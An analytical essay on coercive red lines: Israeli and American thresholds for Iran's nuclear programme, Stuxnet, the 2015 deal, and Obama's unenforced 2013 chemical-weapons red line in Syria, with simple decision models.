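In 2002, American, British and Israeli intelligence discovered that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, 200 miles south of Tehran. Some Israeli officials wanted to bomb it at once, but the prime minister, Ariel Sharon, did not authorise an attack. Instead, someone passed the secret to an Iranian dissident group, which made it public. This account comes from *Will Israel Attack Iran?* by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman (The New York Times, 2012).

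Western governments first demanded that Iran not enrich uranium at all. Britain, France and Germany spent the mid-2000s seeking a deal on those terms, as Lebovic recounts, and in 2006 the UN Security Council began to impose sanctions. But no government backed the demand with a clear military threat. *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman 2018), which draws on interviews with Israeli and American officials, reports that in May 2008 President Bush refused to approve an Israeli attack. Iran had a couple of hundred centrifuges when the negotiations began and almost 20,000 a dozen years later.

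As Iran's plants grew, Israel and the United States changed what they said Iran must not do. By early 2012 Israeli officials complained that the Obama administration had shifted from talking about "threshold prevention", which meant denying Iran a programme that could produce weapons, to "weapons prevention", which meant stopping it from assembling a bomb. That September Netanyahu drew a line between the two, at a stock of partly enriched uranium large enough for one bomb. Each new line allowed something Iran had already done, but crossing it would also be a more believable reason for war.

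### The means and the weapon

In March 2012, Netanyahu and Obama described different thresholds in speeches to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group. Netanyahu's threshold was the capability to build a nuclear weapon, while Obama's was the weapon itself. The Embassy of Israel's *PM Netanyahu at AIPAC Conf 2012* (2012) quotes Netanyahu as saying that Israel would not allow those seeking to destroy it "to possess the means to achieve that goal". The White House's *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference* (2012) quotes Obama as saying, "I have a policy to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon".

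Under Netanyahu's threshold, Israel would have to strike while Iran was still enriching uranium under inspection and might not have decided to build a bomb. Obama could wait until Iran raced for weapon-grade material or began to assemble a device. He said years later that he would have attacked if he had seen Iran "break out", and that he and Netanyahu had argued about what counted as getting the bomb.

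Waiting to act against Iran made sense only if the United States would have warning of an attempt to build a bomb. In a February 2012 interview, Obama said it would have "a pretty long lead time" in which to notice one (*Interview of the President by Jeff Goldberg*, a White House transcript later released by the U.S. Department of State, 2016). In a March 2013 interview, he said Iran would need "over a year or so" and that he didn't want to "cut it too close" (The Forward, *Obama Vows To Block Iran From Making Bomb*).

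Netanyahu doubted that intelligence agencies would give warning if Iran began building a weapon. Western and Israeli intelligence had missed one enrichment plant for more than two years. He told the UN in September 2012 that Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and that nobody else might ever find it (Israeli Prime Minister's Office, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, 2012). Enrichment, by contrast, takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants that outsiders can see and bomb. He therefore set his red line at the last stage he was confident of observing, even though Iran could reach it without having decided to build a weapon.

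The two thresholds also lead to different mistakes. A government that enforces a capability threshold may bomb a country that was never going to build a weapon, and may persuade it to start. Iran could have been such a case, since American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped work on a weapon in 2003. A government that relies on a weapon threshold may miss the signs and learn about the bomb from a nuclear test. By then the country is much more dangerous to attack, as North Korea had become. Everyone can see the first mistake and blames the attacker, while the second can stay hidden for years, which probably inclines most governments to wait unless they expect to be the bomb's first target.

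### Fordow and the zone of immunity

In September 2009 Obama revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Israeli intelligence estimated the plant's depth at 220 feet. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, began to warn that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its programme would have enough know-how, material and buried equipment to survive an attack.

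Immunity is a different measure from closeness to a bomb, because Iran could move towards immunity by shifting centrifuges underground without enriching more uranium. The former Israeli foreign minister Shlomo Ben-Ami wrote in Project Syndicate's *Israel versus America versus Iran* that this move underground was Israel's real red line.

In January 2012 Israel estimated that Iran was about nine months from being able to withstand an Israeli attack and about fifteen months from being able to withstand an American one. Israeli aircraft would have had to fly roughly 1,000 miles and refuel in the air, and they could not carry the heaviest bombs. Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, told Barak that Israel could give the Iranians only "a black eye", whereas the United States could "take out Fordow".

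The American deadline was probably always more than fifteen months away. Bergman reported that the plant was too deep even for the best American bunker-busting bombs, but that same month the Pentagon was hurrying to improve its largest one, the Massive Ordnance Penetrator. Barak later wrote that by 2012 the Americans had heavy precision weapons that Israel "couldn't dream of". Brookings' *The road to the Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that American bombers attacked Fordow in June 2025. Improvements in American bombs postponed the American deadline but not the Israeli one.

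For Israel, H, the harm a strike could undo, would fall close to zero once Iran was immune to an Israeli strike, however dangerous the programme had become. In Korea the main danger of waiting was a more terrible war, but an Israeli prime minister who waited could lose the option to strike and would then have to rely on Washington. Barak says he told Obama, "There are no future contracts in statesmanship." He thought no president could make a promise that far ahead.

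Israelis disagreed about how long an attack would delay Iran. The official view was that an air attack would set Iran back three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, was a minister in 2006 and recalled telling the cabinet that year that the delay would be "not even three months", because Israel would hit the entrances and Iran would rebuild them. Meir Dagan, who ran the Mossad until January 2011, called an attack a "foolish idea" that would achieve only a limited delay and bring a war with Iran's allies Hezbollah and Hamas.

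### Deadlines that passed

Israeli officials and well-connected journalists gave a series of dates by which Iran would be too far along or Israel would attack.

| Date | Warning | When the time ran out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Israeli intelligence projects a complete Iranian nuclear arsenal by 2012 | 2012 | The New York Times |
| November 2011 | Barak says Iran will be immune to an Israeli attack in about three-quarters of a year | August 2012 | Sobelman |
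| January 2012 | Israel estimates nine months to immunity | October 2012 | The New York Times |
| August 2012 | Two leading Israeli columnists report that Netanyahu and Barak want to strike before the American elections | November 2012 | Sobelman |
| September 2012 | Netanyahu says Iran will finish medium enrichment by the next spring or summer | Summer 2013 | Israeli Prime Minister's Office |

Between November 2011 and September 2012, the deadline moved back by about ten months, partly because the speakers switched from measuring immunity to measuring uranium. When Bergman ended his January article by predicting that Israel would strike in 2012, Foreign Policy's *What's new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) remarked that its readers had heard this before.

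Israel seems to have come closer to attacking than the expired dates suggest. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak described three attempts to approve a strike. In 2010 he, Netanyahu and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, wanted to take the question to the cabinet, but the army chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, would not certify that his forces were ready. In 2011 a new army chief, Benny Gantz, said they were ready, and Netanyahu believed he had a majority in an inner group of eight ministers. But as Gantz described the difficulties, including possible casualties, two of them, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, backed away, according to *Barak*, a report on the recordings by the Israeli news site Ynet.

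The 2012 plan to attack conflicted with a joint exercise with American forces. Barak asked Panetta to postpone the exercise and Panetta agreed, but the next opportunity fell just before an election, and the Israeli leaders put off the attack again. CNN translated this part of the recordings, and Barak confirmed to the network that they were authentic.

Barak portrays himself as serious about attacking Iran and blames colleagues for the fact that Israel did not. Steinitz would neither confirm nor deny his account. The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran* supports the part about 2010. It describes an order that year to be ready to attack within hours, to which both Ashkenazi and Dagan objected.

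If Barak is also right about 2011, public statements were a poor guide to how ministers would vote. In January 2012 Ya'alon, who had supposedly lost his nerve in private, told Bergman that Israel would defend itself "in any way and anywhere that we see fit". Tamir Pardo, the head of the Mossad, received an order in 2011 to be ready for an attack within 15 days, and he later admitted that he had wondered all along whether it was a deception. Iran had to estimate p, the chance of punishment, without Pardo's access to the Israeli government.

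### The line on the cartoon bomb

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a drawing of a round bomb with a fuse. It divided the enrichment needed for a weapon into low, medium and high stages. He said Iran had finished the first stage, which put it 70% of the way there. He then drew a line in red marker at the end of the second stage, 90% of the way, as the Associated Press's *Israel's Netanyahu draws his "red line" for Iran* (2012) reported. Those percentages roughly match the share of the separative work that a plant has done by the end of each stage.

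In the speech, "medium" meant uranium enriched to about 20%. Netanyahu did not give the line in kilograms. Bergman had written in January that a bomb would take about 500 pounds (230 kilograms) of this uranium and that Iran had about 175 pounds (80 kilograms). Netanyahu predicted that Iran would complete this stage "by next spring, at most by next summer" and would then need only months, or possibly weeks, to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. He did not say who would punish Iran for crossing the line, or how.

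By the summer of 2013, Iran had not crossed the red line. It had continued to make uranium enriched to 20%, but had converted some of its stock from the gas that centrifuges use into a solid oxide used to make research reactor fuel. Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas, though that takes time and inspectors would probably have noticed. In August 2012 it converted 38% of its stock, according to an opinion column in The Jewish Press. Barak thought this could delay "the moment of truth" by eight to ten months.

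Suppose a country starts with 80 kilograms of enriched uranium and makes 15 more each month. It reaches a red line of 230 kilograms in ten months. If it converts 75 kilograms along the way, it needs fifteen months. If it converts 15 kilograms every month, it can keep enriching uranium without ever reaching the line.

Defenders of the line can say that it worked. Lebovic notes that Iran kept its enriched uranium below a threshold even before it signed an agreement in late 2013. Netanyahu had predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear limit. The limit applied to a quantity that the IAEA regularly measured and published, so Iran could comply without admitting it.

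But Iran could also design its programme around the line, because breakout time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges as well as the size of the stock. If 10,000 machines need eight weeks to turn a given stock into weapon-grade uranium, 20,000 of the same machines need four. Bergman put Iran's working centrifuges at about 10,000 in January 2012, and by late 2013 Iran had almost twice that number installed, though not all were running. Netanyahu complained in the speech that Iran had doubled the centrifuges in its mountain plant within a year, but the line he then drew put no limit on centrifuges.

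It is hard to give the speech much credit, because Iran carried out the August conversion a month before Netanyahu spoke and had a civilian use for the fuel. Earlier Israeli threats may have influenced the conversion. The line may still have helped to hold down Iran's stockpile of 20 percent enriched uranium for a year, which left time for negotiations. It did not keep Iran as many weeks from a bomb as Netanyahu wanted, or stop Iran from moving centrifuges into the mountain.

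### Threats meant for an ally

Netanyahu also wanted to change Obama's mind. Earlier in September he had publicly urged the United States to set a red line of its own, with "consequences". American officials replied that the president needed room to decide, and Panetta complained that people use red lines to "put people in a corner". Sobelman argues that the whole Israeli campaign of 2011 and 2012 was meant to make Washington impose harsher sanctions and issue a firmer threat itself, by letting the United States fear a surprise Israeli attack on Iran.

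Israel did this partly by making preparations that it knew American intelligence would see. It called off a joint exercise planned for May 2012. When Panetta asked for two weeks' warning of an attack, Barak told him he would not get even 24 hours. The Americans responded by sending a senior visitor every few weeks, reasoning that Israel would not start a war while the vice-president or the top American general was on his way there. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, recalled that stopping the Israelis became in some ways a more immediate aim than stopping Iran.

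The campaign got results. In December 2011 the Senate voted unanimously for sanctions on Iran's central bank and oil sector, and the European Union followed with an oil embargo. Iran's crude exports eventually fell by 60%. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, believed Obama would have imposed such sanctions anyway, but perhaps a year later. American diplomats also used the prospect of an Israeli attack to persuade China, India and others to buy less Iranian oil.

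Obama's most famous threat to Iran was largely a message to Israel. When Goldberg observed in an interview that neither Iran's supreme leader nor Netanyahu seemed to trust the phrase "all options on the table", Obama answered that the Israeli government recognised that "as president of the United States, I don't bluff" (reprinted in Tapper 2012, *'I Don't Bluff,' Obama Says on Iran*). Memmott (2012), in *On Iran, Obama Says 'I Don't Bluff'*, quoted an NPR colleague as saying the interview was meant to reassure Israel and keep it from attacking alone. Panetta later described Obama's statement and the AIPAC speech as carefully crafted gestures to the Israelis. Barak wondered at the time whether "I don't bluff" was itself a bluff. Doran (2014), in *Obama Is Bluffing On Iran*, suspected that Obama was also addressing the American supporters of Israel whose votes he wanted in 2012.

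If Israel threatened an attack to obtain sanctions, and obtained them, the threat succeeded even though no attack followed. Obama wanted to keep Israel from attacking, and it did not attack. He also did not have to enforce his own line, because Iran did not build a weapon. Counting all these statements as bluffs would exaggerate how often threats fail.

Iran also heard these threats and could not be sure for whom they were meant. It heard the Americans play them down, too. Martin Dempsey, the top American general, said that an Israeli attack would delay the programme but probably not destroy it, and that he didn't want to be "complicit". An Israeli newspaper reported that Washington had told Iran it would not back an Israeli strike as long as Iran left American interests in the Persian Gulf alone. Publicly restraining an ally signals to the target that punishment is less likely. The threats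 that helped to bring about the sanctions may therefore have lost some of their credibility in Tehran, and each date that passed without an attack gave Iran another reason to discount the next.

It is uncertain how far Iran discounted the Israeli and American threats. Barak thought that fear of an Israeli or American attack had kept Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from ordering a bomb. Barak had an obvious interest in thinking so, but Khamenei apparently never gave the order, and neither country's threats can be dismissed as wholly ineffective.

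### Sabotage

The United States and Israel had meanwhile damaged Natanz without bombing it. In an operation code-named Olympic Games, they infected the plant with a computer worm, which outsiders discovered in 2010 and named Stuxnet. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to a common estimate. Sobelman writes that fear of an Israeli air attack reportedly helped persuade the United States to take part, so this operation, too, was partly an American effort to restrain Israel.

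Stuxnet was one part of a longer campaign. Iranian media reported that two transformers blew up during the first attempt to enrich uranium at Natanz, in April 2006, ruining 50 centrifuges. In 2007 Iran found that insulation parts it had bought on the black market were faulty, and concluded that some of the sellers were front companies. Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers killed four Iranian scientists with bombs or guns. Iran blamed Israel, which never admitted involvement.

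Dagan believed that the sabotage, together with sanctions and diplomatic pressure, had delayed Iran's programme several times. Three senior officers in Israeli military intelligence told Bergman that Iran was still making progress. Both could be right, since a programme can grow while running behind schedule. Israel had also tried sabotage against Iraq. In 1979 its agents blew up equipment at a French port that was meant for an Iraqi reactor. The makers repaired the damage within about a year, and Israel bombed the reactor in 1981.

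Sabotage costs far less than an air war, and a victim who can't prove who did it is under less pressure to retaliate. But secrecy also makes sabotage a poor way to enforce a red line, because the target of an unexplained explosion has to guess which act provoked it and what would prevent the next one.

### The limits agreed in 2015

The Israeli threats also helped bring about negotiations that Netanyahu did not want. Burns, who led secret talks with Iran, said that the Israeli preparations had made the administration more interested in diplomacy because war seemed to be getting closer. A permanent secret channel opened in Oman in March 2013, and that summer Hassan Rouhani, who was more willing to negotiate than his predecessor, became president of Iran. Under an interim deal that November, Iran stopped installing centrifuges and agreed to run down its stock of 20% uranium, which Netanyahu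 had used to define his red line. In return, it got modest relief from sanctions.

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. Its main limits on enrichment were these:

| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 | about 6,000, with roughly 5,000 older machines enriching | 10 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
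| Level of enrichment | up to about 20% before the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Fordow | enrichment plant | research without fissile material | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak so that it would make less plutonium, to give up reprocessing, and to accept wider inspections. The 300 kilograms, weighed as uranium gas, contain about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, a third of what a first bomb needs even if the centrifuges wasted none of it. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time would rise from two or three months to about a year.

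The 2015 deal limited Iran's stock of uranium and also its number of centrifuges, which Netanyahu's line had not covered. But it allowed some enrichment, which the original demand had ruled out, and most of its limits would expire.

Obama and Netanyahu could agree on every number in the deal and still judge it differently, because their red lines differed. Obama's was an Iranian weapon, and he had bombs that could reach Fordow, so a year's warning gave him enough time to strike. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran from gaining the capability to build a weapon, but the deal allowed it to keep the means and to expand them later, when Israel might no longer be able to destroy them. He spoke against the deal before the US Congress in March 2015 and called the finished version a "historic mistake".

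The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had met its first obligations, which ended UN sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, years before any limit in the table was due to expire, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

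## Syria: how the chemical weapons line was drawn, crossed and not enforced, 2012 to 2013

Protests against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, began in the spring of 2011, and his attempt to crush them led to a civil war. In August 2011, Obama called on him to step down. Assad's army held mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Robert Ford, then the American ambassador, recalls in *Obama’s hesitation in Syria* that intelligence reports reached Washington in mid-2012 that the army was moving some of these weapons. In a speech that summer, Obama gave a scripted warning that Assad would have to answer for any use of them. Ben Rhodes, then a deputy national security adviser, says in the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 2*, recorded in 2025, that the warning did not mention a red line.

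Officials met over the weekend of 18 and 19 August 2012 and decided that Obama should warn Assad again in public (Washington Examiner's *Where the red line came from*). On Monday 20 August, he walked into the White House press room unannounced. A reporter asked whether he foresaw using the US military, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". Asked a follow-up question, he spoke of "enormous consequences".

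Obama's red line surprised some of his advisers. In May 2013 officials told The New York Times that the words were "unscripted", and that the plan had been to frighten Assad "without actually trapping the president into any predetermined action" (Outside the Beltway's *Obama Administration Walking Back Obama’s Red Line*). By then Syria had apparently crossed the line, so the officials had a motive to call it a slip. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, later said he hadn't known it was coming. National Review pointed out that the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, and the White House spokesman had both repeated the phrase in December 2012. *The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016) reports that Joe Biden, the vice-president, had repeatedly warned Obama against drawing such a line because he might one day have to enforce it. Obama probably improvised the phrase, but his government chose to keep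 it even though it had months to drop it.

Obama did not specify how much gas would count as "a whole bunch", and saying that his calculus would change committed him only to reconsidering. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, notes that he never explicitly pledged to retaliate with force. PolitiFact (2013), a fact-checking site, found the threat clear enough, and its reading is more convincing because the reporter had asked Obama about using the military.

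The wording had also changed by April 2013, when a White House official described the line as any use of chemical weapons or any transfer of them to terrorist groups. This version was stricter about use, because it no longer mentioned quantity, but looser about movement, covering it only if terrorists received the weapons. The looser wording was convenient for the administration, because Syria had reportedly been moving its weapons before Obama spoke.

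### Sarin without a chain of custody

Reports of small gas attacks came from Homs in December 2012 and from Aleppo and Damascus the following March. On 25 April 2013 the White House told a group of senators that American intelligence believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Assad's government had used sarin on a small scale. The evidence included samples from people's bodies, but the chain of custody was unclear. According to *Source*, a Brookings opinion article, blood samples had taken two weeks to reach Western hands, and officials could not say who had handled them on the way.

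Even a perfect blood sample shows only that someone was exposed to sarin. To order bombing on that evidence, a president also has to believe that the blood came from the place named, that a weapon caused the exposure, that Assad's forces fired it, and that someone in authority ordered them to. If he is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, he can be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

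In the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, held the same day as the letter, the official argued that Assad's government still controlled the weapons, so any use had very likely come from it. He added that Assad was accountable for their security, which made it less important to know who had given the order. He still wanted "airtight" evidence, citing "our own history with intelligence assessments", including those about weapons of mass destruction, alluding to Iraq. Reporters asked whether anyone could meet such a standard during a civil war, and whether Assad would use the delay to go further.

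The opening section's rule for striking, S < H + B, assumes that the rival has certainly crossed the line. Suppose instead that a president puts the chance of a crossing at q, and that bombing a country that had not crossed would do an extra harm, E, on top of the cost of the strike. Striking then pays only if

q > (S + E) / (H + B + E)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H + B is 50, S is 20 and E is 30. The president then needs to be 62.5% sure before he strikes. If he raises his estimate of S to 40, he needs to be 87.5% sure, although the evidence is the same. A leader who doubts the wisdom of striking can therefore ask for more proof in good faith. The memory of Iraq raises E. If a second war on false evidence would do 150 units of harm, and S is still 40, the president needs to be 95% sure.

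Once S reaches 50 in this example, the required certainty reaches 100% and no evidence can justify a strike. A president in that position who keeps asking for evidence is using the request as a pretext, perhaps without admitting it to himself. An outsider will have trouble telling him from a president with real doubts, because both say the same things. A president with real doubts can say in advance what evidence would satisfy him, tries hard to get it, and acts once he has it. If a president gets the evidence and then raises his standard or finds a different objection, doubt was probably not what held him back.

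Obama's government did fairly well by this test in the spring. It gathered samples through the Syrian opposition and twice briefed the head of the UN's investigating team. But it never said what evidence would be enough, beyond words such as "credible" and "corroborated". It also wanted a UN investigation inside Syria, which Assad was able to obstruct by refusing access.

On 13 June 2013, *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* announced that American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times in the past year. The agencies estimated that these attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, in a war that had killed more than 90,000. Rhodes said the use of chemical weapons had changed Obama's calculus, as Obama had said it would. In response, the United States increased its aid to the rebels,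 including direct support for their military council.

Rhodes could not say in public what that support was, but he later told the Miller Center that it was military aid under a secret programme. Obama had turned down an earlier CIA proposal to arm the rebels because he feared that jihadists would get the weapons, and the agency had come back with a more careful version. The aid was a mild substitute for enforcing the red line. The doubts in April about the evidence look genuine, given how little a blood sample can show, but by June the evidence was no longer the obstacle. Obama apparently did not think a few small attacks justified an air war, and his phrase "a whole bunch" left room for that view. Assad had learned that if he gassed people on a small scale, the United States would arm the rebels somewhat better but would not launch missiles at his forces.

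### Ghouta

In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin landed in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Residents began reporting a chemical attack at 2:30 a.m. In less than three hours, three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve gas poisoning. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate reports of earlier chemical attacks.

Counts of the dead differ widely. The American government gave a preliminary figure of 1,429, including at least 426 children, but did not explain how it had reached so exact a number. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee said at least 350, and Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) put the toll in the hundreds. Even the British minimum was more than twice the combined toll of all the earlier attacks that American intelligence had detected, and nobody could now argue about whether the quantity of chemical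 weapons used was large enough to cross the red line.

The evidence of who was responsible was also much better than in the spring. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons*, published on 30 August, describes Syrian chemical weapons personnel at work from 18 August near a site where the army mixed sarin. Satellites detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports on social media. American intelligence also intercepted communications in which a senior official confirmed the attack and worried that the UN inspectors would find evidence of it. Human Rights Watch separately concluded that government forces were probably responsible. Assad denied it but offered no convincing alternative explanation.

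At a National Security Council meeting within a day or so of the attack, everyone seemed to expect a strike. Rhodes recalls General Martin Dempsey, the top American officer, saying that he opposed intervention in Syria but thought the scale of this attack required it. According to Goldberg, only Denis McDonough, the White House chief of staff, explicitly warned of the dangers.

Obama asked for options and told Samantha Power, his ambassador to the UN, to get the UN inspectors out of Syria, but they stayed all week. Rhodes is "very confident" that Obama would have bombed immediately if they had not been there. Rhodes was guessing twelve years later, but Obama also named the inspectors as a reason for waiting, and nearly everything that weakened the case for a strike happened that week.

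James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, interrupted Obama's morning briefing early in the week to tell him that the evidence was robust but not a "slam dunk", a phrase an earlier CIA director had used about Iraq. A Reuters poll found 60% of Americans against a strike and 9% in favour. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told Obama that Germany would not take part. Members of both parties in Congress demanded a vote, partly because they thought Obama had abused his powers in Libya in 2011. On 28 August Obama told interviewers that Syria was responsible but that he had "not made a decision" (PBS NewsHour's *7 Moments You Might Have Missed From Obama’s Interview* (2013)).

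The next evening the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, with a second vote to follow before British forces took part. He lost by 285 votes to 272, and would have won if seven members had switched sides. Cameron accepted the result, and Britain dropped out. The United States could strike without British missiles, but it had lost its usual partner, and Obama had just seen a legislature refuse a leader who asked for its permission.

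### The decision of 30 August

On Friday 30 August, five American destroyers were in the Mediterranean with cruise missiles ready, and France was preparing to join an attack. John Kerry, who had succeeded Clinton as secretary of state, gave a speech that all but announced the attack, which he expected the next day.

Late that afternoon Obama took McDonough for an hour's walk on the White House lawn. He said he was worried that Assad would use civilians as human shields around the targets, and that he was tired of watching Washington drift into wars in Muslim countries. Then he went inside and told his aides that he would ask Congress first. Susan Rice, his national security adviser, had already heard the decision from McDonough in her office doorway. She asked him whether he was joking, according to *In Syria, America Had No Good Options*, an excerpt from her memoir. Neither Kerry nor the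 defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, was in the room, and Kerry learned of it later that evening.

Obama gave Goldberg four reasons for not striking Syria. UN inspectors were still on the ground, and Cameron had lost his vote in Parliament. The most important reason, Obama said, was that a missile strike could not destroy the chemical weapons, so Assad could survive it, claim to have defied the United States, and accuse it of acting illegally without a UN mandate. Obama also believed that a president's power to use force was broad but not unlimited.

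According to The Century Foundation, the Pentagon estimated that air strikes could eliminate only about 25 to 30% of Syria's chemical arsenal. Bombing the depots might also have released clouds of sarin, so the military planned to target the units that had delivered the gas. Planners also doubted that they could inflict the right amount of damage. A light attack might only provoke Assad, while a heavy one might bring down his government and leave hundreds of tons of chemical agents to whoever reached the depots first.

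The inspectors were a weaker reason to hold off, since they left Syria the next day. The depots had been just as dangerous to bomb in August 2012, when Obama drew the line. If missiles could do so little about chemical weapons, that was a reason to be careful about making the threat as well as carrying it out. Obama said at the time that his government had prepared a range of contingency plans, but it seems to have examined closely what a punitive strike would achieve only after Assad had crossed the line.

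In his television address of 10 September, Obama said the strike was meant to deter Assad from using chemical weapons again, degrade his ability to do so, and show the world that the United States would not tolerate their use (GovInfo (2013)). A strike could achieve all three aims without destroying most of the stockpile, provided that Assad feared another strike.

Rhodes answers that Obama did not expect the first strike to be the last. Assad might use gas again, and Obama would then have to bomb again without legal authority or public support. In public, though, Obama promised no ground troops and no prolonged air campaign, and Kerry said the attack would be "unbelievably small". These promises were meant for Americans who feared another Iraq, but they also showed Assad that the cost of punishment, C in the opening section, would be low.

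Most of the officials who objected worried about the consequences of backing down. Rice argued in the Oval Office that it would do serious and lasting damage to American credibility. She also warned that Obama would weaken his own powers as commander in chief, according to AllSides' *Inside White House, a Head-Spinning Reversal on Chemical Weapons* (2013). Biden had said in that week's meetings that "big nations don't bluff". Clinton, by then out of office, said privately, "If you say you're going to strike, you have to strike." Panetta thought that once a president had drawn the line, his credibility and the country's were at stake. Philip Gordon, Obama's former Middle East adviser, also came to think Obama should have attacked.

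Obama gave almost no weight to credibility as a reason to strike. He used to say in the White House that bombing someone to prove you are willing to bomb is about the worst reason to use force. Since the other benefits of a strike were small, almost any drawback was enough to rule it out. Kerry had argued for an attack in August 2013 partly to protect American credibility, but by 2016 he had no patience with that argument, because bombing would have left the weapons in Syria for the jihadist group Islamic State to fight over.

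### Looking for votes

On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided on a strike and would ask Congress to authorise it. He also said he had the authority to act without a vote.

Critics suspected that Obama wanted Congress to stop him. Biden denied it, telling Goldberg that Obama "didn't go to Congress to get himself off the hook", but that he knew he would have "a very short ride" without the public behind him. The test for pretexts gives a mixed result here. The administration, led by Kerry, lobbied hard, though many members of Congress assumed that Obama would be just as happy to lose. Asked on 9 September whether he would strike if Congress refused, he said he hadn't decided (The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Savannah Guthrie of NBC's "Nightly News"* (2013)). That answer suggests he wasn't looking only for an excuse, because he could have promised to obey the vote.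 But he would hardly have asked Congress if he had been determined to strike.

Obama's senior adviser Dan Pfeiffer had put the chance that Congress would balk at 40%, which proved too low. On 4 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a limited use of force by 10 votes to 7, and for a time the White House gained some support in the full Senate. The Republican-controlled House of Representatives seemed unwinnable. Some Republicans who had demanded a harder line on Assad now opposed using force, and many Democrats were listening to voters who wanted no more wars. Rhodes remembers that "even the Senate started to slip away a little bit".

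Obama's description of the red line also changed. In Stockholm on 4 September he said, "I didn't set a red line", and argued that the world had set it by banning chemical weapons. Treaties did ban their use, but they did not commit the United States to military action, and Obama himself had spoken of "enormous consequences".

### An offhand answer in London

On 9 September a reporter in London asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could "turn over every single bit of his chemical weapons" within a week, but that he wasn't about to and "it can't be done, obviously". Within an hour and a half, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, telephoned to say it was a good idea.

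The answer was less accidental than it looked. Obama told Goldberg that he had taken Vladimir Putin aside at a summit in St Petersburg the previous week and said that a strike would be unnecessary if Putin made Assad give up the weapons. Kerry said he had already discussed the idea with Lavrov, and with Netanyahu, who liked it. Rhodes, who was with Obama at the summit, doesn't know who raised it first. All three Americans had an interest in making the outcome look planned, but their accounts are broadly consistent, and Russia took up the offer too quickly for the idea to have been new to it.

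Syria responded publicly the same day. Obama called the Russian and Syrian statements "a potentially positive development" and said he would take them with a grain of salt. They gave him a welcome way out, since he was about to lose a vote in the House. Assad and Putin may have known from press reports that he lacked the votes. But Obama had not ruled out acting without Congress, and the destroyers were still in place. Assad may have been willing to give up a great deal to remove even a small chance of war with the United States.

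Obama began his address of 10 September, written to win over Congress, by explaining why the United States should strike. In the last part, as Judis (2013) observed, he put off the strike and asked Congress to postpone its vote. Kerry and Lavrov then negotiated in Geneva.

The United States and Russia announced an agreement on 14 September 2013. Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and hand over its arsenal for destruction. It later handed over most of it. If Syria did not comply, or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, "should impose measures" under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows sanctions and force. The United States called off the strike, and neither house of Congress voted on whether to authorize it.

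## The disarmament deal that replaced the strike

A government that decides against the force it threatened usually takes some other action, because it still has to answer for the threat. A substitute response reduces the damage from backing down. Scholars call the domestic part of that damage "audience costs", the punishment that voters and political opponents impose on a leader who makes a threat and then fails to act. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) points out that research on these costs had looked at leaders who take no action, whereas real leaders often "back up" to a milder policy, such as sanctions after a threat of force.

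The opening section imagined a state that would lose 30 by striking and 20 by backing down, over a crossing that did it 12 of harm. Striking leaves that state 2 better off than doing nothing. If it could instead impose sanctions that lose it 3, undo none of the harm, and spare it 8 of the 20, it would be 5 better off than doing nothing, so it would choose sanctions over striking. The rival in that example, which had a one-in-five chance of facing a state willing to strike, would then have no chance of facing one. An alternative that helps the threatening state after a crossing can therefore weaken its threat beforehand.

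A substitute can still deter a rival if it hurts enough. The imagined rival gained 10 by crossing the line, so it would still cross if it expected to lose 5 from sanctions, but not if it expected to lose 15.

Syria eventually faced three kinds of substitute for a strike. The first removes the forbidden capability. Stuxnet did this temporarily by wrecking Iranian centrifuges, and a disarmament agreement can do it more thoroughly. The second punishes the owner but leaves the weapons in place, as sanctions mostly did in North Korea. The third and easiest only shows disapproval, for example through a condemnation or a commission of inquiry. Governments announce all three in similarly stern language, and it can take months to see whether the rival has lost anything.

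### Shipping out the declared stockpile

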